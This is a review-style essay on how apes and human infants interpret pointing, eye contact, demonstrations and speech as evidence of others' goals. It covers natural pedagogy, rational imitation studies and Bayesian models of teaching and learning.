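*Captive great apes follow human pointing gestures*, presented by Allritz, Bohn and colleagues in 2026, addresses this more directly. They tested 39 apes of four species with five gestures over 240 trials. The gestures were based on how caretakers and apes actually interact, and varied in how clearly they indicated a place and how strongly they signaled communication. The apes followed the points, but did only marginally better when the place or the signal to communicate was as clear as possible. Allritz and colleagues conclude that following a point can no longer be said to separate humans from other apes,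 but that apes have only a limited understanding of what the gesture refers to or of the intention behind it.

Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Nine sanctuary chimpanzees chose which of two boxes to open to get tools for reaching grapes. They chose correctly in 73% of trials when the experimenter pointed, called their names and made the grunts that chimpanzees make over food. They chose correctly in 53% when the experimenter pointed silently, and in 46% when the experimenter grunted and gazed without pointing or calling their names. Melis and colleagues argue that chimpanzees understand helpful intentions but give people little attention while looking for food.

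Their experiment shows that the sounds helped, but not why. Calling a name is an ostensive cue, but it also makes the listener look up. According to Melis and colleagues, earlier eye-tracking work found that chimpanzees follow a gaze about equally well after ostensive and non-ostensive attention-getters. A plain noise paired with pointing might therefore have worked as well as the name, but the experiment didn't test this. The results also fit with those of Allritz and colleagues if the apes in that study were already watching the person, since extra signals would then have added little. If the sounds helped only by getting the apes' attention, ostensive cues would matter much less to apes than they do to human infants under the theory that infants come prepared to learn from such cues.

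### Pointing for someone who doesn't know

Captive apes also point, mostly to get food from people. In *Context-sensitive adjustment of pointing in great apes*, Tauzin, Bohn and colleagues (2020) placed a grape and a less desirable slice of carrot behind a clear panel with a single hole for pointing. When the hole wasn't in front of the grape, apes bent a finger toward it or pointed from behind the panel in 39% of trials, but they did this for the carrot in only 5%. Failed attempts to reach the food would not explain these adjustments.

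But the apes did not seem to consider what the person might misunderstand. When the carrot lay directly between the ape and the grape, a straight point could mean either. Apes pointed from the side in 18% of these trials and in 20% of trials where nothing lay in front of the grape and a straight point would have been clear. They were apparently adjusting to the grape's distance. In another experiment, Tauzin and colleagues found no evidence that apes adjusted their points to what the person knew about the food's location.

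Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, reported that bonobos adjust their pointing to what a partner has seen. A bonobo watched someone hide food under one of three cups and got the food if a human partner found it. The partner sat behind a barrier that either had a window or blocked the view, then waited ten seconds and asked aloud where the food was. Three male bonobos, with 24 trials of each kind, pointed more often and sooner when the partner had not seen the food being hidden.

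Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, objects that the bonobos could have learned when to point from rewards. In practice trials, the partner always saw the hiding and the bonobos got the food without pointing. When the barrier blocked the partner's view and they did not point, they got it only a third of the time. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign of learning in their data, which counts against the bonobos having learned the pattern during the test. But the bonobos may have arrived with a habit of pointing and dropped it only when the partner saw the hiding, because practice had shown that pointing was unnecessary then.

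Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, raise a different problem. The bonobos may have pointed because that made a good outcome more likely, without having any view about what their partner knew. Similarly, a prisoner who sees a stranger outside the window will point to the key without knowing what the stranger knows. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Reply to Royka and Santos*, concede that their experiment alone cannot rule this out. They endorse the proposal to test whether apes expect an ignorant person to look for information, or are surprised when such a person makes an unlikely correct guess.

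Even if bonobos recognize a partner's ignorance, they may be pointing to change what he knows or only what he does. Townrow and Krupenye leave this question open. To get a grape, a bonobo needs the partner to reach for the right cup, and it could point to make him do so without understanding that people can be informed.

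## How do eye contact and direct address change what infants learn from an action?

An adult who shows a child how to open a milk carton usually looks at her, says her name and makes sure she is watching. An adult who just wants some milk opens the carton in the same way but ignores her. From watching him, she can learn that he wants milk. If an adult is showing her, she can also learn how to open cartons of that kind.

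Csibra and Gergely (2009), in *Natural pedagogy*, propose that human infants come prepared to use the difference between watching an action and being shown it. Any single observation concerns particular objects at one time and place, so a learner who only watches normally needs many observations before she can generalize. A demonstration can give her general knowledge at once if she trusts that the adult chose it for that purpose. This is most useful when she can't see why people do something in a certain way.

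Csibra and Gergely claim that infants are sensitive to ostensive cues, such as eye contact and the high, singsong speech that adults use with babies, and expect these cues to refer to something. For example, if a woman greets an 8-month-old and then looks behind a barrier, the infant expects to find an object there. Csibra and Gergely's most distinctive claim is that infants take what someone shows them as general knowledge about a kind of thing, rather than as a fact about the here and now. Tomasello, by contrast, traces human communication to a motive to cooperate on shared goals.

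Great apes gain little from ostensive cues. It is unclear whether the cues do more than attract attention, in either apes or infants.

### Pressing a lamp with the forehead

Infants expect other people to act efficiently, but they sometimes copy an inefficient action. In a study by Andrew Meltzoff, 14-month-olds watched an adult light up a box by pressing it with his forehead, and about two thirds of them did the same a week later. In *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király tested whether infants' imitation depends on why the adult uses her head. The adult pretended to be cold and put a blanket around her shoulders. She either held it closed with both hands or laid her free hands on the table beside the box. *Reasoning about Instrumental and Communicative Agency in Human Infancy* (Jacob and Gergely, 2012) reports that 69% of infants copied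 the head action when her hands were free and 21% when they were occupied.

The original explanation was that infants assumed a woman with free hands must have some reason for lighting a lamp with her head, and copied her to find out what it was. Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013), in *Beyond rational imitation*, criticize this account because it treats both copying and not copying as evidence that infants are rational. They propose instead that infants take the action as a lesson and look for what is new in it. If the woman is holding a blanket, infants can see why she uses her head, and they learn only that touching the lamp lights it. If her hands are free, they see no such reason, so they take using the head to be part of what she is teaching.

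In that case, infants should make this distinction only when the model addresses them. Király and colleagues tested 69 infants aged 14 months. The model made eye contact with some of them and called them by name. With the others, she got their attention with a buzzer and touched the lamp with her head without looking at or speaking to them. Ten minutes later, each infant could play with the lamp. The table gives the number who tried the head-touch.

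| | Hands free | Hands occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Model addressed the infant | 11 of 17 (65%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Model ignored the infant | 5 of 17 (29%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |

When the model addressed infants directly, it changed whether their copying depended on her hands being free. It did not simply make them copy more. Overall, 44% copied her when she addressed them and 37% when she did not.

All of the infants used their hands first, and their hands always lit the lamp, while only about two thirds of those who tried the head-touch lit it that way. So the infants did not think the head worked better. Király and colleagues conclude that infants who saw the hands-free lesson attributed two goals to the model, to light the lamp and to do it with the head. An infant who sees someone take a needless detour normally has reason to doubt that she has understood the goal, but when the adult is addressing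 her, the needless part may be what the adult means to teach.

However, only one of 14 infants copied the model when she stopped two centimeters short of the lamp and it stayed dark. In another test, infants returned a week after seeing the full action. Nine of 13 copied it with the model in the room, and nine of 18 copied it with only a parent there. This suggests they were not copying just to please her, although the groups were too small to rule that out.

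Words can also affect which part of an action a child copies. Csibra and Gergely describe an experiment in which toddlers watch an adult make a toy mouse hop across a table into a house. The toddlers usually put the mouse in the house without making it hop. If the adult first tells them that the mouse lives there, they copy the hopping more often, presumably because they already know where the mouse goes and take the hopping as the new information.

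The head-touch results may have a simpler explanation. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, argue that a woman clutching a blanket distracts infants from what she does with her head. When they changed how conspicuous the surroundings were, the results were the opposite of what the rational account predicts. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (2017) reports that infants copied the head-touch from memory but showed no evidence of rational inference.

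Király and colleagues reply that the blanket was just as distracting when the model ignored the infants, so distraction should have produced the same difference in that condition. But Heyes (2016), in *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy*, points out that the ignored infants watched from the floor two meters away and moved to the table for the test, while the others sat at the table from the start. The infants on the floor copied the head-touch almost as often overall, so they must have seen and remembered it, but at that distance they may have missed what the model's hands were doing. Jacob and Gergely mention a later replication with a modified procedure, but it addressed a different criticism.

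Heyes also cites a study in which 18-month-olds did not copy the head-touch, even when the model addressed them, if they had already discovered that they could light the lamp with their hands. Heyes sees this as a problem for the theory, because teaching could not pass on a culture intact if children's own experience overrode it so easily. Király and colleagues think the result fits the theory, because there is nothing to teach a child who already knows how to use the lamp.

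### "She likes this" or "this is good"

A smile at an object can mean that the person likes it or that the object is good. *Communicating Shared Knowledge in Infancy* (Egyed, Király and Gergely, 2013) tested which of these 18-month-olds infer. According to Jacob and Gergely, a woman looked at one unfamiliar object with pleasure and at another with disgust. She first made eye contact with some infants and spoke to them, but did neither with others. After she left, a second woman came in and asked for one of the objects without looking at either.

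Infants reliably gave the second woman the object that the first woman had liked only when the first woman had addressed them. But when the first woman was the one who asked, infants she had not addressed reliably gave her the object she had liked. They had therefore noticed and remembered her preference, so inattention can't explain why they did not extend it to someone else. Apparently, they had concluded that she liked the object, while the infants she addressed had concluded that the object was good.

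Younger infants also seem to treat a preference as personal when they see someone choose. In *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?* (2018), 13-month-olds repeatedly watched an actor pick one object over another. They expected her to pick the same shape in a new color, but had no expectation about what a different actor would pick.

Ostensive cues can therefore hide a person's preference. Suppose a father dislikes broccoli but wants his daughter to eat it, so he looks at her, takes a bite and beams. Say the probability that he beams at her is 0.95 if he likes broccoli and 0.90 if he doesn't. An observer who starts out 50% sure that he likes it ends up 51% sure. If he were eating alone, the probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.1, and seeing him beam would leave the same observer 89% sure. When he beams at his daughter, the observer learns little about his taste but a good deal about his intention to get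 her to eat broccoli.

The infants in Egyed's experiment had never seen what the second woman liked, but those whom the first woman had addressed acted as if they knew. In inverse planning terms, the lesson had changed their prior. Children who receive the same lessons will tend to agree about what strangers want, even when a stranger has unusual tastes, and some human agreement about goals may arise this way.

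### Do infants need eye contact to follow a gaze?

Most of the evidence that infants expect ostensive cues to refer to something came from a 2008 experiment by Senju and Csibra, in which 6-month-olds watched a video of a woman turning toward one of two objects. The infants followed her gaze if she had first looked at them or spoken to them as adults speak to babies, but not if a moving cartoon had appeared over her face instead. Csibra and Gergely concluded that infants this young follow a gaze because they expect someone to tell them about something.

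In *Is ostension any more than attention?*, Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014) suspected that anything striking would get infants to follow a person's gaze as well as eye contact does. They showed 22 six-month-olds videos of a woman looking down at a table with a toy on either side of her. She then either looked up at the infant, nodded, shivered while still looking down, or did nothing, before turning to one of the toys. Infants followed her gaze after eye contact and after the shiver, but not when she had done nothing. The results for nodding were borderline. Because a shiver isn't addressed to anyone, the researchers declared a central claim of natural pedagogy false.

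Csibra, Hernik and colleagues, in *For the record*, replied that the study used one-sided statistical tests, which make it easier to reach significance. With the stricter tests usual in this field, infants reliably followed the woman's gaze only after eye contact. The study had also overstated its effect sizes by more than a factor of two. Infants had looked at the woman's face for at least 250 milliseconds less when she did nothing before turning, so they may have missed the turn.

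These corrections are fair, but they leave little difference between the effects of eye contact and shivering. The effect is 0.46 standard deviations after eye contact and 0.44 after a shiver, using the formula that Csibra and colleagues recommend. Under the stricter test, the effect of eye contact narrowly meets the conventional threshold for significance, while that of shivering narrowly misses it.

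Csibra and colleagues also objected that each infant had seen every kind of video, so eye contact in one could have affected how the infant watched the next. *Gaze Following Is Not Dependent on Ostensive Cues* (Gredebäck, Astor and Fawcett, 2018) avoided this problem by assigning 94 six-month-olds to separate groups. Infants again followed the woman's gaze whether or not she gave signs that she meant to communicate.

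*Learning Process of Gaze Following* (2020) notes that other researchers replicated the original result with infants aged 5 to 7 months in Vanuatu, so it doesn't depend entirely on a Western style of parenting. *The Development of Gaze Following in Monolingual and Bilingual Infants* (2021) used Senju and Csibra's task with more than 300 infants at eleven laboratories. It compared infants who heard one language with infants who heard two, so its results provide little evidence about whether eye contact is necessary.

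Eye contact helps infants follow a gaze, but they can also follow one without being addressed. It is less clear that attention explains the whole effect. Csibra and colleagues object that their critics never define attention, and that it is circular to call a cue "attention-grabbing" because infants respond to it. Researchers could avoid this circularity by measuring something else that might drive the response, such as arousal. *Gaze following* (2022), a review, cites work showing that infants follow a gaze more readily when they are more aroused.

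Following a gaze is also different from expecting an object at the end of it. Petzold (2019) measured infants' pupils, which widen with surprise. A woman pointed toward a screen, which then opened to show either a toy or an empty surface. At 12 months, infants' pupils were wider in response to the empty surface when the woman had pointed than when nobody had. A nonsocial cue also drew their attention to the screen but did not make them expect an object. This supports Csibra and Gergely's claim about reference, at least at 12 months. The 8-month-olds showed no such expectation, although Csibra and Gergely cite looking-time evidence that infants of that age expect an object where someone has looked.

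### What infants remember about an object

If infants take a lesson to be about a kind of thing, they should remember what the object looks like rather than where it is. Yoon, Johnson and Csibra reported this pattern in 9-month-olds in 2008. An actor either reached for an object without addressing the infant or addressed the infant and pointed at the object. The object then went out of sight for five seconds. Infants who had seen the reach noticed if the object came back in a different place, but not if a different object had replaced it. Those who had been addressed and seen the pointing noticed a different object but not a different place, even though pointing picks out an object by its place.

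If an adult repeatedly hides a toy in one container and then hides it in another, infants often keep searching in the first. Csibra and Gergely use the same idea to explain this mistake, suggesting that infants may take the hiding as a lesson about where such toys belong. When experimenters removed the eye contact and speech that usually accompany the task, infants made the mistake much less often.

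*Evaluating the Replicability and Specificity of Evidence for Natural Pedagogy Theory* (Silverstein, 2020), a doctoral thesis, describes two failed attempts to replicate the memory effect. Silverstein chose this effect because it was the hardest part of the evidence to explain by simpler mechanisms. The new experiments were not exact copies, because they also reduced possible confounds and tracked attention more closely. But an effect that disappears when researchers remove confounds is poor support for the theory. In another of Silverstein's studies, two-year-olds preferred to pass on a simple action rather than one that an adult had deliberately taught them.

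*Direct and Observed Joint Attention Modulate 9-Month-Old Infants' Object Encoding* (2023) reports that infants processed objects differently when they met them in an interaction with an adult, and that the same thing happened when they only watched two other people interact. The important factor may be shared attention to an object, whether or not anyone is addressing the infant. A 2026 paper by Kaplan, Monroy and Yu, listed in the *Research Digest* of the eye-tracking glasses maker Pupil Labs, reports that infants pay attention to everyday activity that isn't directed at them.

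The claim that infants treat lessons as general knowledge now rests mainly on the head-touch studies, Egyed's experiment and a few others. One of these, *Seeing behind the surface* (Kovács, Téglás and colleagues, 2016), found that a communicative demonstration helped 12-month-olds work out which category an object belonged to. Egyed's result is the most persuasive because the infants whom the woman ignored had clearly learned her preference. But Gergely is an author of all this work, and the preference for helpers that Lucca and colleagues failed to replicate also began as a striking result from one group. An independent, large-scale replication of Egyed's experiment would be more useful than another study of gaze.

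### Born to be taught, or taught to be taught?

Heyes accepts that infants respond to eye contact and to the way adults speak to babies, but doubts that these responses evolved for teaching. Newborns look longer at a face that is looking at them, but in the researchers' pictures those faces also looked more like a typical face, which may be what the newborns preferred. Even newborns whose parents were born deaf prefer the way adults speak to babies, which makes an inborn preference plausible. But dogs and horses respond to similar sounds, so the preference may be an old one that serves social bonding. Infants also like things that respond to what they do, but so do newly hatched quail, which are not taught.

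In Heyes's account, infants start with a few general tendencies, such as following movement with their eyes, and learn the rest. An infant who turns to where her mother is looking often sees something interesting. If this happens more often after her mother has looked at her, ordinary reward learning will make her more likely to follow a gaze after eye contact. She doesn't need to understand that anyone is trying to tell her something. Adult dogs show much the same pattern, perhaps because people have trained them in the same way.

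Later studies give this account some support. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* (2021) reports that infants follow a gaze more readily to the side than up or down, as researchers had predicted from a robot that learned the skill. It also reports that nobody has yet found true gaze following in newborns. In *Social and emotional contexts predict the development of gaze following*, Astor, Lindskog and colleagues (2020) tracked 118 infants and found that the quality of their attachment predicted how early they began to follow a gaze. These results don't rule out an inborn component, since a partly inborn skill can still develop with experience.

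For goal attribution, the origin of this sensitivity matters less than its effect by 18 months, when a child may draw different conclusions from the same smile depending on whether it was meant for her. But the two accounts make different predictions about how much people vary. Csibra and Gergely acknowledge that the frequency and manner of teaching differ widely between cultures, although they think some form of teaching is universal. If Heyes is right, children who grow up with less direct teaching should be slower to treat an adult's smile as a lesson and more likely to see it as a sign of what that adult likes.

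## What does a demonstration reveal when the demonstrator is teaching?

What a child learns from an adult's smile may depend on whether the adult means it for her, and the same is true of longer sequences of actions. A learner who knows that someone is teaching her can also consider what else the teacher could have done and why the teacher didn't do it.

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this with two equations. In them, h is a hypothesis the learner might believe, and d is an example the teacher might show:

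P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P_teacher(d | h′) × P(h′)

In the first equation, a teacher who knows that h is true favors examples that would make the learner more confident of h. The parameter α sets the strength of this preference. With α at zero, the teacher picks any true example at random, and with a very large α she always picks the best one. Shafto and colleagues set it to 1. The second equation is Bayes' rule, with the sum running over all hypotheses. The learner considers how likely a helpful teacher would be to choose this example if each hypothesis were true.

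Each equation depends on the other. One way to solve them is to start with a learner who thinks examples are chosen at random, work out what a teacher would show that learner, then work out what a learner who expects such a teacher would conclude, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

### Two paths to the library

Suppose two paths lead to a library. A newcomer thinks the rules are equally likely to allow only the left path or both paths. She sees a stranger walk to the library by the left path. He was certain to take it if only the left path is allowed, but would have taken it half the time if both are. Her confidence that only the left path is allowed rises from 1/2 to 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 2/3.

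Now suppose the man is a guide who knows the rules and wants her to learn them. If both paths were open, he would usually go right, because that would prove it, while going left would push her toward the wrong answer. If he would go left only 10% of the time in that case, then when he goes left, her confidence that the right path is closed rises to 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. The stranger also went left, but the guide would probably have gone right to show her that path if it were open.

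The equations give a 10% chance that the guide goes left after four rounds of reasoning. In the first round, he considers a newcomer who takes him for an ordinary walker. She will give "both" a probability of 1/3 if he goes left and 1 if he goes right. With α at 1, he chooses in proportion to these numbers, so he goes left a quarter of the time. In each later round, he allows for what she now expects of him.

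| Round | Chance that the guide goes left if both paths are open | Newcomer's confidence in "only left" after seeing him go left |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary walker | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1/10 | 0.91 |

If the rounds went on forever, the guide would never go left when both paths were open, and a single left turn would make the newcomer certain. People probably don't reason that far. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, note that models of this kind get their predictive power from the first few rounds. A guide who tries harder to be clear also needs fewer rounds. With α at 2, he reaches 10% in the first.

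Shafto and colleagues tested the model with a game about hidden rectangles, played by 73 students. Some taught by marking two points on a board, and the computer labeled each point as inside or outside the rectangle. Adjusted for area, 87% of their inside points were in the corners, and nearly all of their outside points were close to the edge. When other students believed that a teacher had picked two inside points, they tended to draw a rectangle with those points in its corners, but students who had picked the points themselves did not.

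The model's predictions were less accurate when one point was inside and the other outside. Students who had already played the teacher put the inside point near a corner, as predicted, but those who had only been learners tended to do the opposite. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people who have taught remember what they chose to show and don't have to work it out again. If so, learners may often miss part of what a teacher's choice implies.

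This model is compatible with Csibra and Gergely's theory of natural pedagogy but differs from it. Shafto and colleagues treat infants' expectation of being taught general knowledge as part of the prior, P(h), while their own model changes the likelihood, P_teacher(d | h).

### Showing a route and simply taking it

In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues applied the model to goals. Their teacher knows a reward function and chooses a route that will help an observer infer it. She assumes the observer thinks she is only trying to reach a destination.

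In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Two of the goals were on the right side of the grid, one above the other. Someone heading for the upper goal could go right and then up, but going right first would also suit someone heading for the lower goal. Going up first makes the goal clear sooner. Although every route eventually revealed the goal by ending there, people who were showing it to a partner took the clearer route in 1.82 of three trials on average, compared with 1.05 for those who were only trying to reach it.

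In the second experiment, colored tiles lay between the start and a yellow tile worth points. Each of three colors was either safe or lost the player two points when stepped on, and all 58 participants knew which were safe. Those playing only for points took short routes. Those whose partner would later have to cross a different grid wandered over the safe colors and looped back and forth between them. They returned to places they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others, and earned just as many points. The loops were an inefficient way to reach the yellow tile, but walking straight there over plain white tiles would not have shown whether the blue ones, for example, were safe.

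Ho and colleagues then gave the routes to a standard program for inverse reinforcement learning, which treats every route as an ordinary attempt to earn reward. The program came closer to the true reward function when it learned from people who were showing. A learner can therefore benefit from teaching without recognizing it, since a teacher may simply provide better evidence. But the researchers had barred the program from giving any colored tile a value above zero. Without that limit, it might have given blue tiles a positive value because someone circled on them.

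### What a teacher leaves out

When a teacher shows one thing and stops, a learner may conclude there is nothing else to show. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), tested this on 85 preschoolers with a toy made of colored pipes. The toy had four hidden functions: pulling one tube made a squeak, a button inside another tube turned on a light, a pad played music, and a pair of tubes held a mirror that reversed the child's face.

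A woman told one group of children that she would show them how her toy worked, then made it squeak twice. She gave a second group the same lesson but then broke off, saying that she had forgotten to write something down. With a third group, she pretended that she had just found the toy and made it squeak by accident. With a fourth group, she didn't make it squeak. She then invited every child to play with the toy and figure out how it worked.

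On average, children who had received the complete lesson tried 4.0 different actions and found 0.72 of the three remaining functions. Averages in the other groups ranged from 5.3 to 6.2 actions and from 1.15 to 1.3 functions. Children who had received the complete lesson also spent 68% of their playing time on the squeaker, compared with 53% after the interrupted lesson and 38% after the supposed accident.

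The model predicts this result because a helpful teacher who knew of four functions would show all four, so a teacher who shows one and stops has given evidence that there are no others. An interruption weakens that evidence, because she might have gone on. The interrupted group also makes it harder to explain the result by the woman's manner or words, since those children got the same eye contact and heard the same sentences.

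In a second experiment, some of the 64 children only overheard the lesson. Children the woman taught directly tried 3.1 actions, and those who overheard her teaching another child explored almost as little, trying 3.9. Those who overheard her teaching their own parent tried 5.3. Children tried 5.1 if she made the toy squeak while saying to herself that she liked doing it, which gave them evidence about what she enjoyed but little about what else the toy could do.

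Bonawitz and colleagues think children expect another child to know about as much as they do, so a lesson suited to one suits the other, while an adult might need a different lesson. Children may also have paid less attention when the woman spoke to a familiar parent, although they learned about the squeaker equally well in both cases. These preschoolers could treat an action as teaching even when the teacher was addressing someone else, so they did not need ostensive cues directed at them. The interrupted lesson suggests that such cues were also not enough to make them treat an action as teaching. Infants may depend on these cues more.

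### Showing and telling

Even a well-chosen demonstration can be ambiguous. If a teacher picks up a solid pink triangle, she may want the learner to notice its color, its shape, its solid fill or some combination. Three-month-olds face a similar problem when a hand always reaches for the same toy in the same place. A teacher who can talk can say which features matter.

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared teaching by message with teaching by demonstration in an online game that 416 people played in pairs. The learner moved a figure around a screen to collect objects that each won or lost a point, and the teacher could see which did which. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent the learner messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. In the simplest version, one feature, such as color, determined whether an object won or lost a point. The harder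 rules combined features, and one teacher explained such a rule as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes".

At the end, learners said which of the eight possible kinds of object were good. Those who had received messages did better, and their advantage grew as the rules became more complex. Learners who had watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule simpler than the true one, though the evidence for this was weak.

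To find out why language did better, Sumers and colleagues ran a second experiment with 568 people, in which some teachers could see where the good objects were but not their colors, shapes or fills. Their written messages had to refer to particular places on the screen, and learners who read them did much worse on the harder rule. Demonstrations worked about as well as before. This supports the idea that language helps because it can name the features that matter.

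An earlier study, *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020), shows how badly language can fail when teacher and learner don't see the same things. Among its 164 pairs, learners taught by chat averaged 100 points if the teacher could see the same shapes and colors, and 59 if not, the same as people who played without a teacher. Learners taught by demonstration averaged 98 when the teacher could see the shapes and colors and 105 when the teacher could not. But demonstrations mostly taught them that circles were good. Only learners whose chat partner saw the same colors gave enough weight to the most valuable combination of shape and color.

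Demonstration remained effective because most teachers played for the highest score, which required knowing only what each object was worth. In the 2023 study, 75% of demonstrations earned the maximum. In the 2020 study, the teachers' own points didn't count, so they could have picked objects purely to teach, but most did not. They had only eight seconds, which left little time for the loops that people made in *Showing versus Doing*. These experiments therefore compare language with something close to ordinary behavior, and demonstrations designed to teach might do better.

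Language's advantage over demonstration probably doesn't come only from the many words people already share. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) trained pairs of neural networks that had to invent a code from scratch. Demonstrations worked better when objects came in three colors and three shapes, and the invented code worked better when there were more of each. However, these networks learned from 128,000 games and may not resemble human learners.

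Goals can be as complicated as the rules in these games. Suppose Ana takes cake unless the fruit is ripe and she has time to peel it. She could explain that in a sentence, but a colleague who only watched her at lunch might need months to work it out.

### Mistaking conduct for teaching, and teaching for conduct

A learner gains from reasoning about a teacher only if she is right that someone is teaching. The newcomer at the library will be overconfident if she mistakes an ordinary walker for a guide. Suppose three people in a row go left, which happens one time in eight if both paths are open and each person chooses at random. She will be 89% sure that only the left path is open if she takes them for ordinary walkers, but 99.9% sure if she thinks each is a guide choosing independently to teach her.

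An observer who mistakes a guide for an ordinary walker learns less than she could, ending up 67% sure instead of 91%. She may also misjudge what the guide wants. If she sees the guide loop around on blue tiles and doesn't realize the guide is showing that they are safe, she may decide that the guide enjoys it.

Shafto and colleagues induced both mistakes in an experiment with lines of different lengths. They first asked 28 people to pick three lines to teach someone how much the lengths varied, and nearly half chose a short one, a medium one and a long one. Then 84 other people saw three lines and judged which other lengths belonged to the same category. Some saw lines that a teacher had picked and others saw lines picked at random, and the researchers told half of each group the wrong source. People who saw random lines but thought a teacher had picked them accepted the narrowest range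 of lengths. Random lines tend to be close to the average, and these people apparently took them to mark the limits of the category. The broadest range came from people who saw a teacher's widely spaced lines but thought they were random.

A learner who isn't sure whether someone is teaching can allow for both possibilities. If the newcomer thinks there is an even chance that the man is a guide, the probability that he would go left with both paths open is 30%, halfway between 10% and 50%. Seeing him go left should then make her about 77% sure that the right path is closed. How he moves can help her judge whether he is teaching. *Communication in Action* reports that people who are demonstrating something often slow down, exaggerate, pause and repeat the important parts. Eye contact and being called by name could also help, because they make it more likely that he chose the action for her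 benefit. Machines that learn from people can also misjudge whether someone is teaching.

When a learner sees a lesson where there is none, or thinks a lesson is complete when it isn't, the mistake may be especially hard to correct if it stops the learner from looking further. The newcomer will discover her error as soon as someone takes the right path, but a child who thinks a toy only squeaks has little reason to look inside the other tube for a button.

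## When does speech become evidence of intention, and what if language comes late?

Naming the feature that matters helps a learner only if she knows the word for it. One-year-olds know few words, but they may still realize that one person can tell another what she wants. If so, they can treat speech as evidence about a goal before they understand the words.

Language may also help people recognize goals indirectly. When Ana tells a colleague that she really wanted the fruit, her words are evidence about her. But the colleague has also spent decades hearing people explain why others do things, which may have made him better at thinking about minds in general, including the mind of a stranger who never speaks. Studies of infants can show whether people treat speech as evidence, but to find out whether language improves people's ability to think about minds, researchers have studied deaf people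 who were exposed to language late.

### A word and a cough

In *Twelve-month-old infants recognize that speech can communicate unobservable intentions*, Vouloumanos, Onishi and Pogue (2012) showed 48 infants a scene with two women. The first woman, alone, tried several times to put a ring on a funnel just out of her reach. The second, who had not seen this, then appeared alone and handled the rings without stacking them in any new way. Finally the two appeared together, but the first woman now sat behind a window too small to reach through. She looked at the rings, made eye contact with the second woman, and either said "koba", a made-up word, or coughed with the same intonation.

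Each infant saw one of three endings: the second woman put the ring on the funnel, tried and failed, or took another ring off the funnel and stacked it on the one on the floor. After "koba", infants looked longer at the failed attempt and the wrong stacking than at the success. After the cough, they looked about equally long at all three endings. Infants also looked longer at the success after the cough than after the word, as if surprised that the second woman knew what to do.

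By the end, the infants had good evidence of what the first woman wanted. If they had expected anyone to finish her task, regardless of what that person knew, they should have reacted the same way to the cough as to the word. They apparently kept track of what the second woman could know, and took the word, but not the cough, as a way for her to find out what the first woman wanted.

The theory of natural pedagogy suggests another explanation, that infants took "koba" as a lesson about what to do with funnels. If so, it shouldn't matter who had tried to stack the ring. Vouloumanos and colleagues tested this with 16 more infants, who saw a man try to stack the ring before a woman said "koba". These infants looked at the success about as long as at a failure, and longer than the earlier infants had when the speaker had made the attempt. Infants seem to have taken the word to convey the speaker's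 own goal. Only eight infants saw each ending, so the finding needs support from other experiments.

Some of that support comes from a simpler task in *Understanding the abstract role of speech in communication at 12 months* (Martin, Onishi and Vouloumanos, 2012). A woman repeatedly picked one of two objects, then lost access to both and turned to a second woman, who offered her one. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when the second woman offered the wrong object if the first woman had said "koba", but not if she had coughed or stayed silent. A cheerful exclamation did not have this effect either, nor did "koba" when the second woman said it, since she did not know which object the first woman wanted.

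Six-month-olds, who understand a handful of words at most, respond in the same way. In Vouloumanos, Martin and Onishi's *Do 6-month-olds understand that speech can communicate?*, infants who had heard the word looked for 21.3 seconds when the second woman offered the wrong object and 7.9 seconds when she offered the right one. After a cough, the times were 21.5 and 30.8 seconds, which did not differ reliably. If the second woman had watched the earlier choices, infants expected her to offer the right object even after a cough (18.1 seconds for the wrong object, 9.0 for the right one). However, the six-month-olds saw only a choice between visible objects, so it is unclear whether they know that speech can convey a goal nobody has achieved.

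### When a sound counts as telling

In all of these experiments, infants had already seen what the speaker wanted. To use speech as evidence, they would have to work out what someone wants from the fact that she spoke and from what happened next. *Twelve-Month-Olds' Understanding of Intention Transfer through Communication* (Cheung, Xiao and Lai, 2012) tested this with 70 infants from Cantonese-speaking families. A woman sat in front of a toy lion and a toy pig and spoke Japanese. A second woman then reached for one of the toys. After three rounds of this, the first woman, who had never touched either toy, reached for one herself.

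Infants looked longer if the first woman took the toy that the second woman had ignored. Apparently they had concluded that the second woman was carrying out the first woman's wishes. They drew the same conclusion when the first woman had clapped instead of speaking, but not when she had sat in silence or read the same Japanese aloud from a book.

The sound of speech is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient. Cheung and colleagues suggest that infants look for the reason behind a sound. A book explains why someone is reading aloud, and a tickle in the throat explains a cough, but a person who claps for no visible reason may be trying to communicate. The researchers discarded data from 47 of the 117 infants they tested, mostly because of crying, fussing or disagreement between the observers who timed the infants' looking, so this result also needs to be replicated.

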